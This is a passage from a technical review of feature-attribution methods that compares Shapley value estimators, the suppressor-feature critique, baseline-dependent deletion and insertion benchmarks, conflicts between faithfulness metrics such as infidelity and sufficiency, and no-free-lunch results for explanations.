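*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) did this for five estimators on eight datasets, with 40 model runs per feature. Permutation SHAP samples random orders of the features, Kernel SHAP uses weighted regression on sampled groups of features, and Leverage SHAP improves the choice of groups. The paper's own Tree MSR trains decision trees to predict the output for each group, calculates the trees' Shapley values exactly, and corrects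 them using the trees' errors on groups left out of the training. Linear MSR does the same with a linear formula instead of trees. The table gives the squared error relative to the size of the true values, in units of 0.0001.

| Estimator | Average over eight datasets | Breast cancer data |
|---|---|---|
| Tree MSR | 1.35 | 3.1 |
| Leverage SHAP | 4.57 | 9.7 |
| Linear MSR | 5.35 | 10.3 |
| Kernel SHAP | 8.76 | 23.0 |
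| Permutation SHAP | 14.8 | 10.7 |

Tree MSR had the lowest error on seven of the eight datasets. The order of the methods below it is less stable. Kernel SHAP has a lower average error than Permutation SHAP, but twice the error on the breast cancer data. Tree MSR does worse than Kernel SHAP when there are few runs, because the trees have too few examples to learn from.

The choice of models may have helped Tree MSR. For datasets with 30 or more features, Witter and colleagues explained a random forest because exact Shapley values are practical to compute for trees. A tree-based estimator should approximate another tree model easily. That can't be the whole explanation, because Tree MSR also performed best on three smaller datasets where the model was a neural network.

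Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, tested 11 estimators with roughly 100 runs per feature, including their own, OddSHAP. It exploits a symmetry in the Shapley value. Any value function $v$ is the sum of an odd part and an even part,

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(S^c)}{2}$$

where $S^c$ contains all the features outside $S$. The even part never affects the Shapley values. Take the classifier that recognises a cat from either eye, so that $v$ is 0 when both eyes are covered and 1 otherwise. Its even part is ½ for no eyes, 1 for either eye alone and ½ for both. Revealing the left eye first adds ½ to this part, and revealing it second subtracts ½, so the average is zero. OddSHAP therefore spends its effort on fitting only the odd part.

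OddSHAP came first on four of the eight tasks and second on the other four. Six of the ten other methods did worse than OddSHAP on every task, so on this evidence it dominates them. Three others each did better than OddSHAP on at least one task. One of these, FFD-RD, had less than a sixth of OddSHAP's error on the cancer data but about 40 times OddSHAP's error on an image classifier.

The two studies produced opposite rankings for one pair of estimators. In Witter and colleagues' breast cancer test, Tree MSR had about a third of Leverage SHAP's error. In the cancer test by Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, the tree-based estimator from the same family had about nine times Leverage SHAP's error. The studies used different numbers of runs and may have explained different models or used different versions of the estimator. Any of these differences could reverse the order. In both studies, the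 developers of the winning estimator ran the comparison, and Witter worked on both.

Which method is better can even depend on whether they are compared by number of samples or by number of evaluations of the value function. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares versions of KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP that sample in pairs. For the same number of samples, PermutationSHAP's estimates vary much less, but with ten features each of its samples takes 20 evaluations, compared with two for KernelSHAP. The paper recommends KernelSHAP when these evaluations account for most of the computation.

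An estimate can get the sizes of attributions wrong and still rank them almost correctly. *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026) applies Permutation SHAP to a problem with eight groups of features. With 16 random permutations, the average normalised error was 47%, but the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the exact one and put the right group first 96% of the time.

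All these tests need exact answers, which researchers have mostly had only for tree models and very small neural networks. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) warn that results from such models may not carry over to realistic networks, and they extend exact calculation to larger networks. For each feature, their algorithm computes guaranteed limits on how much adding it to any group of other features can change the model's output. It then splits the groups into those with and without some second feature, computes tighter limits for each half, and repeats. This gives lower and upper bounds on the feature's Shapley value, which eventually meet. That can take exponentially long, but even before the bounds meet, any estimate outside them is certainly wrong.

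### A feature that cancels noise

A more basic objection applies even to exact Shapley values. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that popular attribution methods assign importance to features unrelated to the prediction target.

Suppose a model has to recover a signal $s$ from two measurements, the signal plus noise, $x_1 = s + n$, and the noise alone, $x_2 = n$. Let the signal and the noise be independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which returns the signal exactly. On its own, $x_2$ provides no information about the signal, but without it the best prediction is $x_1/2$, with an average squared error of ½ instead of 0. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor.

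If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, then $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$ and the output is 1. With zero as the baseline, the measures from the earlier sections give:

| Measure | Applies to | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | This prediction | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion and marginal SHAP | This prediction | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional SHAP | This prediction | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Total Sobol' index | All inputs | 1 | 0.5 |
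| First-order Sobol' index | All inputs | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the first-order index gives $x_2$ zero credit, because it measures what one can learn from each feature alone. The credit $x_2$ gets from other methods can also be arbitrarily large. If the second instrument records the noise at a tenth of its size, the best model is $x_1 - 10x_2$, and the gradient ranks the suppressor $x_2$ far above $x_1$, the feature that contains the signal.

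In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees that age was "important" could easily conclude that older people are at greater risk, which is false in this example.

To rule out such mistakes, Haufe and colleagues propose the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features statistically associated with the target. According to them, the gradient, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations all lack it. Tests that remove a feature and measure the drop in the model's accuracy can't detect the problem, because removing $x_2$ does make the predictions worse.

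Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that the property is a minimum requirement. A method that gave every feature zero would satisfy it. They also describe a more useful method, called Pattern, which relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. In the noise example, the covariance with the output is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so Pattern gives the suppressor a score of zero. But Pattern can also give a high score to a feature the model ignores. The model $f = x_1$ from the previous section doesn't use $x_2$, but the two features are correlated. The covariances are 1 and 0.8, so they don't show which features the model uses.

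### What the explanation is about

Freiesleben and König list "XAI methods can be wrong" as one of the field's misconceptions, referring to experiments where researchers alter a model so that SHAP or LIME gives almost any explanation the researchers want. They think a simple explanation has to leave out much of a complex model, and that each method still correctly describes the part it covers. They also ask researchers to say whether they are explaining the model's prediction or the real-world quantity it predicts. On this view, the −2 for $x_2$ correctly describes the model and is a mistake only if someone takes it as a fact about the signal.

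This reply needs refining, because the model in the example is perfect. Its prediction always equals the signal, so $x_2$ is unrelated to the prediction as well as to the target. The two verdicts differ because they concern different changes. If a faulty sensor adds 1 to $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ alone, the output falls by 1. If the noise rises by 1, both measurements rise by 1 and the output stays the same. Freiesleben and König's scheme can accommodate this, since it also separates a model's inputs from the real quantities they represent, and causal explanations from associations.

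Haufe and colleagues could accept most of this. They agree that developers may want to know which features a model uses, for instance to delete the unused ones, and that no single explanation serves every purpose. But they object that people also use the same numbers to check models for bias, make scientific discoveries and choose medical interventions.

In their hiring example, a test overstates men's ability by one point and understates women's by one point, while true ability is the same on average. A model that uses each applicant's sex can correct these errors and treat both groups equally. An attribution method would attribute part of the model's output to sex, and a regulator might then order the company to remove that input. If the company then used the raw test score, men would score two points higher on average. The attribution would be accurate about the model, but the regulator's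 order would have introduced the bias it was meant to prevent.

Explanatory pluralism is the view in philosophy of science that different purposes call for different kinds of explanation. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) distinguishes four kinds by what each helps people change or control. Diagnostic explanations identify what inside a model produced a particular output. Expectation explanations describe the model's general behaviour. Explication makes an output understandable to a particular person, and role explanations justify using the model in its social setting. Yao judges each kind by its own standard, so a clear presentation can't make up for a false diagnosis.

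Yao classes saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values as diagnostic methods. This kind of pluralism explains why none of them can justify using a model in hiring, but it doesn't excuse a diagnostic method that diagnoses badly or settle which one to use. Yao borrows the idea that a cause is something people could manipulate to change an effect. By that standard, $x_2$ deserves credit, because changing it alone changes the output. Yao also recommends calling such methods "AI model diagnostics" so that people don't give them too much authority, just as plane crash investigators use the flight recorder but also look at the pilots, the maintenance and the regulations.

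### The demand for a stated problem

The suppressor dispute would be easier to settle if developers said what their numbers were supposed to mean. Haufe and colleagues complain that the developers of LIME never defined which features it should highlight, so importance is simply whatever the algorithm outputs. For the three-feature function in the previous section, LIME gave $x_2$ a value of 0.75 with one setting and 1 with another, and nobody can say which is wrong without a stated target.

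Moshkovitz and colleagues make the same complaint about LIME's settings, and 26.5% of the practitioners they surveyed said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask researchers who propose a method to define the problem it solves, including what it explains and to whom. The definition doesn't have to be purely mathematical, but an experiment must be able to refute the claims. They consider counterfactual explanations a good example to follow, because the goal of finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision is clear enough to test.

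They also consider the objection that definitions can wait, because deep learning made great progress before anyone had a good theory of it and explainability might do the same. They answer that deep learning researchers could see their progress because predictions became measurably more accurate, while explainability has no comparable measure. This seems right for methods without a target, but less so for the estimators of Sobol' indices and Shapley values, whose errors researchers can measure and have greatly reduced.

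Stating a problem doesn't guarantee that it is the right one. A developer could technically meet the demand by declaring that the goal is to compute Shapley values with a zero baseline. Haufe and colleagues therefore want developers to first ask users what they need to know, then write a formal definition, and only then design a method. They concede that no formal proof can show that a definition captures what users meant, and suggest that teams from several disciplines work on it together.

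### Faults under either view

Pluralists and their critics can agree that a total Sobol' index of −2.01, a Shapley estimate outside its proven bounds, and a DGSM estimate made up mostly of noise are all wrong. Each is wrong as an estimate of its own target, whatever purpose it is used for. An estimator is also worse on either view if it needs more runs to reach the same accuracy on every model its users care about, unless it has another advantage such as simpler code.

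Both sides also have reason to reject a false claim about what a method is for. If a company advertises exact Shapley values as a way to discover risk factors for a disease, the age example shows that the claim is false, even though every value is correct. Freiesleben and König would ask the company to explain how to interpret the values, and Haufe and colleagues would ask it for a different method. If the company instead offers the values as a guide to which data feeds could disturb the model's output, it is correct to give age credit and would be an error to give it zero.

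## Do faithfulness benchmarks show which method is best?

Researchers can measure an estimator's error when they know the exact Sobol' index or Shapley value. A gradient map and a SHAP map have different target quantities, so researchers can't compare them this way. Faithfulness benchmarks test explanations against the model. The tester changes the input, runs the model again and checks whether the output moves as the explanation implies. The ranking depends on how the tester changes the input, and some ways of changing it inherently favour one of the methods being compared.

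### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks first, and adds up the model's outputs after each removal to get a score. If the top-ranked features matter, the output falls quickly, so a lower score is better. The insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so a higher score is better.

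The tester also needs a baseline to stand in for the removed features. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$ at the point (5, 3), where the output is 8. Suppose one explanation names $x_1$ first and another names $x_2$ first. The tester could replace removed features with zeros or with their averages, which here are 5 and 0:

| Replacement values | Removed first | Output after one removal | Output after two | Deletion score |
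|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $x_1$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 0) | $x_2$ | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (5, 0) | $x_1$ | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| (5, 0) | $x_2$ | 5 | 5 | 10 |

With zeros, the explanation that ranks $x_1$ first wins, but with averages the other one does, because $x_1$ already has its average value and replacing it doesn't change the output. Insertion gives the same two winners, by 13 to 11 with zeros and by 16 to 13 with averages. Both choices are valid, since zeros suit someone who wants to know what makes up the output of 8, and averages suit someone asking why it is above its usual 5.

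Occlusion gives the two features scores of 5 and 3 with a baseline of zeros, and 0 and 3 with a baseline of averages. Each version of occlusion therefore performs best on the test that uses its own baseline.

### Different ways to blank out a pixel

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, looked for this effect in real image classifiers. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using a standard network called ResNet50 and 11 different baselines. The baselines included random noise, single values such as zero or the mean, local averages or shuffled patches, and versions of the image that kept part of its frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline, and deletion was just as unreliable for a vision transformer, a different type of network.

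The same thing happens in linear models, where Picard and colleagues work out which methods get the best possible score. With a baseline of zeros, removing a feature lowers the output by its weight times its value, so the best order ranks features by that product. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all produce this order. So does RISE, which scores a pixel by averaging the output over random masks that leave it visible.

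Their second baseline adds noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, which changes the output by half the feature's weight on average, whatever the feature's value. They conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad are then optimal, but with this noise the gradient's order gives the worst deletion score when the weights are positive, because adding a positive amount to a feature raises the output. Their conclusion would hold for noise that is negative on average. Even then, the baseline can decide which method wins in a model as simple as $3x_1 + x_2$. At (1, 5), the gradient ranks $x_1$ first and gradient times input ranks $x_2$ first. If removed features are set to zero, gradient times input gets the better (lower) deletion score, 3 against 5. If each removal instead subtracts ½ from the feature on average, the gradient does better, with 12.5 against 13.5.

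Insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet50, but that may not be a good reason to prefer the test, because Picard and colleagues found that, on average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the model's training data. They measured this by each image's distance to the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. Insertion starts from a completely blanked image, so methods score well if they quickly make the image resemble the training data again. For deletion, most of the score came from images closer to the training data.

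### A baseline made for each model

Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove information without making the image too strange for the model. None of the existing baselines did both well. Many still carried information for the model, which confidently assigned a class to images containing only the baseline.

Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The tester removes the snow, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's output hardly changes, so an explanation that correctly identified the snow gets a low score.

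To fix this, they compute a baseline image for each classifier. An optimiser searches for an image that produces zero activity just before the network's final layer, so that only the fixed constants in that layer affect the output. It also keeps the strength of each frequency equal to the dataset average, which makes the image more natural. This baseline gave a better trade-off than existing ones between removing information and staying close to the training data. However, the optimiser may not find the best image, and a better trade-off doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct. In the example at (5, 3), both sets of replacement values could be ordinary inputs and still produce opposite winners.

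Another proposed repair, symmetric relevance gain, subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. Its developers found it more stable across baselines, but when Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 methods and ten baselines, the ranking still depended on the baseline. Another test, ROAR, removes the top-ranked features from the training data and trains a new model. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests because the new model has seen such altered inputs, but every score requires a full round of training. ROAR also tests a different model from the one being explained. If two features are identical, the new model can use whichever one remains, so removing a feature the original model relied on may have no effect.

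### Infidelity and its built-in winners

Deletion uses only the order of the features, whereas infidelity also tests the numbers. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for an attribution $\phi$ as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input. The explanation predicts that the output will fall by $I \cdot \phi$, the sum of each feature's change times its attribution. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better.

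The tester has to choose which changes to try. Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods are each optimal for a particular choice. The three-feature function from earlier, $\min(2x_1, 1) + 1.5\,x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), shows how this works. LIME appears here with the setting that halves a copy's weight for every removed feature. Removed features become zero, and the first row divides the error by the square of the step:

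| Changes tested | Gradient | Occlusion | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tiny step in one feature | **0** | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Removal of one feature | 0.33 | **0** | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Removal of a random group | 0.79 | 0.64 | **0.21** | 0.32 |
| Removal of all three features | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | **0** |

Each method ranks first once. (The random group is equally likely to be any of the seven possible groups.) The rankings follow from what the methods compute. The gradient is the effect of a tiny step, occlusion is the effect of removing one feature, and SHAP values always add up to the effect of removing all the features. Integrated Gradients would tie with SHAP because it gives the same numbers for this function. Yeh and colleagues show that a particular weighting of the groups makes the Shapley value optimal in general.

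A benchmark score can therefore measure the same quantity that one of the compared methods computes. This is reasonable if users want that quantity, because the score then shows how close each method comes to it. An engineer who wants to know the effect of losing one sensor should judge every method by its errors on single removals, and use occlusion if there is enough compute to run it. But when a benchmark averages over single removals, occlusion ranks first because of how the score is defined, so the ranking is not evidence that occlusion is the most faithful method in general.

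Infidelity can also penalise a method for the units of its scores. For $x_1 + x_2$ at (5, 3), the gradient is (1, 1) and its infidelity is zero. The SHAP values with a zero baseline are (5, 3), because they already include the size of each feature. If the tester puts them into the formula and removes one feature at a time, the formula multiplies by the features again and predicts falls of 25 and 9 instead of 5 and 3. The infidelity is then 218. Dividing the SHAP values by the feature values first would reduce this to zero. Yeh and colleagues therefore say that slope-like attributions and attributions already multiplied by the input should be compared separately.

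### Stability under small changes

Stability scores measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Yeh and colleagues use max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attributions within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(\phi, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|$$

An explanation method that returns the same numbers for every input gets a perfect stability score of zero, so stability is useful only alongside a measure of faithfulness.

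The ranking by stability also depends on the model and the input. For $x_1 + x_2$, the gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so its max-sensitivity is zero, while occlusion changes with the features. For $\min(2x_1, 1)$, the gradient jumps from 2 to 0 as $x_1$ passes ½, however small $r$ is. With $r = 0.01$, occlusion changes by at most 0.02 there. The gradient is therefore less stable than occlusion near ½, even though it correctly gives the model's slope on each side.

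Yeh and colleagues show that stability and faithfulness don't always conflict. Averaging an explanation over nearby inputs makes it more stable, and a moderate amount of averaging often lowers its infidelity too.

### Scores that contradict each other

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) warned early on, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, that such scores may not measure the same thing. They tested four attribution methods on a classifier of small photographs, along with an edge detector. The edge detector outlines shapes without using the classifier, so it can't explain what the classifier does.

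When they replaced the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input ranked first if they used the dataset mean, and SHAP ranked first if they used random colours. They then replaced the least relevant pixels first, which should leave the output almost unchanged if the explanation is good. In this test, the edge detector was one of the two best methods and gradient times input was last. Edge detectors give low relevance to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the mean removes little that the classifier needs.

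A third score compares each pixel's relevance with the effect of changing that pixel alone. Its rank correlation with the most-relevant-first score was between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the attribution method. The rankings also varied from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means random rankings, the highest consistency was 0.48, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The method with the best average could easily do worse than other methods on a given image. Tomsett and colleagues used only one model and one dataset, and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

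*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega, calls two criteria rank-non-equivalent if they rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders for at least one model and input. The paper proves this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness using a model with four on-off features. The model's output is 20 when all four are on, and switching off one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature.

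| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency: fall when only the top two remain (low is good) | Comprehensiveness: fall when the top two go (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But its top two features alone produce an output of 1, while the second explanation's top two produce 7. The third explanation's top two are the pair whose removal lowers the output most. Each explanation can do best on a different test because the features interact.

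The definition requires only one reversal, so the proof doesn't show how often these criteria disagree on real models. Tomsett and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of this, though for a different set of scores.

### Choosing a criterion for a purpose

Shanklin and colleagues break eight criteria down into three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They don't think the disagreement comes from measurement error. A list of important features could mean that the output depends on them (comprehensiveness) or that they are enough on their own to produce it (sufficiency), so a tester has to decide which claim to test.

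Shanklin and colleagues say the decision should rest on what the explanation is about, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves. In their example, American lenders that refuse credit must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to divide the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors, then naming the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a particular faithfulness criterion, so the bank's method would always win a benchmark based on that criterion.

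In their view, there are good reasons in this setting to choose a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and applicants want to know where they fell short. One example in the official guidance also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo illustration instead used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

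The setting doesn't determine how to treat interactions between features. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice that lists the top two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor the notice names. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

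Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case. But when two problems are each enough to trigger a penalty, it would assign no importance to either, just as occlusion assigned none to either of the cat's eyes. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open and ask lenders to justify whichever rule they use. Their approach narrows the choice of criterion for one purpose, which isn't enough to rank methods in general.

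### VARSHAP and the average of many scores

Many benchmark designers average several scores instead of choosing one. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 methods on 20 scores in a benchmark called LATEC. It found a high risk that conflicting scores would make rankings unreliable, and proposed a more robust evaluation scheme. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) used a similar benchmark to test a new local method.

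VARSHAP varies the features randomly around the input and uses Shapley values to divide the resulting variance of the output among the features. Gajewski and colleagues designed it because SHAP's explanation of one prediction can change when the model changes only for very different inputs. In their example, altering the model's formula for a distant group of patients turned one feature's SHAP value for a patient from positive to negative, although the model's behaviour near that patient stayed the same. They call this a flaw in SHAP, which it is for someone who wants to know how the model behaves near that patient, but not for someone who wants to compare the patient with the whole population.

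They tested eight versions of three methods on handwritten digits, wine quality and Parkinson's disease data, with three models for each dataset. VARSHAP's setting $\sigma$ controls how far the features vary, and LIME's setting controls how few features it uses. The table gives each version's overall average rank, where 1 is best. Each of the other columns gives its average rank on three scores of one type. The two faithfulness columns use the same three scores, but one replaces features with random values and the other with a fixed "black" value.

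| Method | Overall | Faithfulness, random | Faithfulness, black | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VARSHAP, σ = 0.6 | 3.39 | 2.84 | 4.88 | 3.52 | 2.37 |
| VARSHAP, σ = 1.0 | 3.39 | 2.63 | 5.42 | 3.76 | 1.96 |
| VARSHAP, σ = 0.3 | 3.64 | 2.79 | 5.13 | 3.62 | 3.04 |
| KernelSHAP, sampled data | 3.74 | 2.09 | 6.21 | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| KernelSHAP, zero baseline | 4.86 | 5.92 | 3.88 | 4.10 | 4.37 |
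| LIME, 1.5 | 5.51 | 6.59 | 3.13 | 5.71 | 6.37 |
| LIME, 5.0 | 5.67 | 6.50 | 3.63 | 5.57 | 6.74 |
| LIME, 0.5 | 5.81 | 6.67 | 3.75 | 5.76 | 6.92 |

(The overall ranks aren't plain means of the 12 individual scores, which would give KernelSHAP with sampled data 4.12, but plain means produce the same order apart from separating the tie at the top.)

Changing the replacement value almost reverses the faithfulness ranking. With random values, KernelSHAP with sampled data comes first and the three versions of LIME come last. With black values, LIME takes the top three places and KernelSHAP with sampled data comes last. The rank correlation between the two rankings is −0.93.

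The two versions of KernelSHAP are especially informative because they differ mainly in how they fill in absent features. The version that samples from the data does much better when the test replaces features with random values, and the version with a zero baseline does better when the test replaces them with black. This is what one would expect if each test favours methods that remove features much as it does.

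VARSHAP ranks first overall but leads neither faithfulness column. It leads on robustness and on complexity, where short or concentrated explanations score better. Some of its advantage on complexity may come from using variance, which squares the weights of a linear model, as in the Sobol' indices of $3x_1 + x_2$. If the features vary equally, squaring makes the explanation look more concentrated without changing the order of the features.

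Even the scores within one column can conflict. VARSHAP with $\sigma = 0.3$ had the best average rank on max-sensitivity, 1.71, and the worst on relative input stability, another robustness score, 6.86. None of the eight entries matches or beats another on all 12 scores.

The overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each of the conflicting scores gets. Someone who cares only about faithfulness with a black baseline would choose LIME, which has the three lowest places overall. Each average rank also covers at most nine combinations of dataset and model, so the gap between 3.39 and 3.64 is weak evidence that the methods differ. VARSHAP's developers also chose the scores and adjusted the scores' settings, although they say they did so to get a suitable spread of values. Theorems about combining criteria limit what a different averaging rule could achieve.

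### The case for using several scores

Defenders of benchmarks can still argue that a varied set of scores exposes bad methods. Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector scored very well when they changed the least relevant pixels first, but it had the lowest average score when they changed pixels one at a time. An explanation that never changes has perfect stability but will usually do badly on infidelity. Tomsett and colleagues advise developers to use several scores for this reason, and Sarpong and Commey add that researchers should report disagreements between the scores.

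Researchers can also test the scores on deliberately useless methods. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) applied 14 scores to nine real methods and three dummy methods, such as random maps. The results for the dummies showed limits in how reliably the scores rank methods. Some scores were also highly correlated, so averaging them all would count nearly the same evidence several times.

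Real methods can score well above random attributions on faithfulness benchmarks. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that SHAP had an average rank-based faithfulness score of about 0.62 on California house prices, against about 0 for random attributions. On a harder task with 11 correlated chemical features, the scores were only about 0.3, still far above random. These results are good evidence that the methods detect something about the model, but they don't show which of two methods with similar scores is better.

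Tests with a known answer are more informative. In another of Gajewski and colleagues' experiments, the model was exactly $|x_1 + x_2|$, and a third feature had no effect. SHAP and VARSHAP gave that feature almost no importance near the point where the function bends, but LIME gave it a substantial share. The third feature cannot affect this model's output under any choice of baseline, so LIME's result is an error for anyone who wants to know which features the model uses. *XAI-Units* (2025) benchmarks methods with unit tests and argues that, without known correct attributions, scores usually indicate only roughly how methods compare.

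Researchers can apply the same idea to the scores by measuring diagnosticity, which is how often a score rates a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends this measure to explanations in words by editing models to control which facts they rely on. If a model relies on the fact that Rihanna is a singer to answer that she isn't a researcher, a good score should rate an explanation that mentions singing above one that mentions album sales.

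Measured diagnosticity can be low. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) tested versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text classifiers and found average diagnosticity of 0.394 and 0.349. New versions that account for attribution size averaged 0.529 and 0.462. Random guessing would give 0.5 if there were no ties, so even the better versions are unreliable for comparing a single pair of explanations. The four metrics also ranked the attribution methods differently.

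Some of that disagreement may come from unequal tests. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a test can remove more information from a text for some methods than for others, which may unfairly penalise some of them. It corrects the newer scores for the expected loss of information. This makes comparisons fairer for a given claim about the model, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency still test different claims.

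## Do impossibility theorems rule out a single ranking of methods?

Benchmark scores conflict partly because the benchmarks test different claims about a model. One method might still do best on all of them, or some fair rule might combine their scores into one ranking. Several theorems limit both possibilities, but they don't prove that ranking explanation methods is always impossible, and one of them gives a reason to prefer some methods to others for a particular task.

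### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat an explanation as a simple model that imitates the complex one around a given input. The simple model is usually linear, and its weights are the attributions. An analyst chooses a neighbourhood (a distribution of changed inputs) and a measure of error, then finds the simple model with the lowest average error. Eight common methods fit this description. For example, the gradient uses tiny random changes, SmoothGrad uses larger ones, and Integrated Gradients shrinks all the features towards zero together. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion set features to zero, but weight the possible combinations differently.

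Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood. There is always another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least

$$d = \min_{g}\, \max_{x}\, |f(x) - g(x)|$$

where $g$ ranges over the simple models and $x$ over all inputs. (The theorem also holds for other measures of error.) The proof is short. Every simple model has an error of at least $d$ at some input, by the definition of $d$. So one finds the input where the given explanation does worst and chooses a neighbourhood that reaches it.

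The tangent to $f = x^2$ at $x = 1$ is the line $2x - 1$. Its error is $(x-1)^2$, which is at most 0.01 within 0.1 of that point but 4 at $x = 3$. For inputs from −1 to 3, the line with the smallest worst-case error is $2x + 1$, which is off by 2 at both ends and in the middle, so every line is off by at least 2 somewhere in that range. If the model were itself a straight line, $d$ would be zero and one explanation could be perfect everywhere.

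The name of the theorem can mislead. The classic no-free-lunch theorems in optimization show that all algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Han and colleagues prove nothing of the kind about explanations, and in a given neighbourhood one explanation can be much better than another. Here are the largest errors of three lines that all pass through the point (1, 1):

| Line | Inputs from 0.9 to 1.1 | Inputs from 0 to 1 |
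|---|---|---|
| $2x - 1$ (the gradient) | 0.01 | 1 |
| $x$ (Integrated Gradients or occlusion, zero baseline) | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| $2 - x$ | 0.31 | 2 |

The gradient's line is best close to the point, and the line $x$ is best over the longer interval. The line $2 - x$ is worst in both neighbourhoods, so a user who cares only about these two can discard it. Han and colleagues likewise conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies a neighbourhood, and that a best one exists once they do.

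They saw the same pattern in a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. For 100 test cases, they changed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely affect the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

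Han and colleagues also suggest narrowing the choice by requiring that an explanation of a linear model recover its weights. In the earlier example of $3x_1 + x_2$ at (0.1, 1), the gradient passes because it gives 3 and 1, while Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP fail because they give 0.3 and 1. The rule therefore favours slope-based methods for continuous features. That suits a user who wants slopes, but a user who wants to know what makes up the output of 1.3 needs 0.3 and 1. Han and colleagues point out that a small change to how these methods measure error would make Integrated Gradients pass too.

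Their objection to methods that only switch features on and off is stronger. Like Morris's large steps, such methods can miss oscillations between the points they compare. If $f = \sin(2\pi x)$ and the input is 1, occlusion gives the feature no importance, because the output is 0 whether the feature is on ($x = 1$) or off ($x = 0$).

### What complete and linear attributions can't reveal

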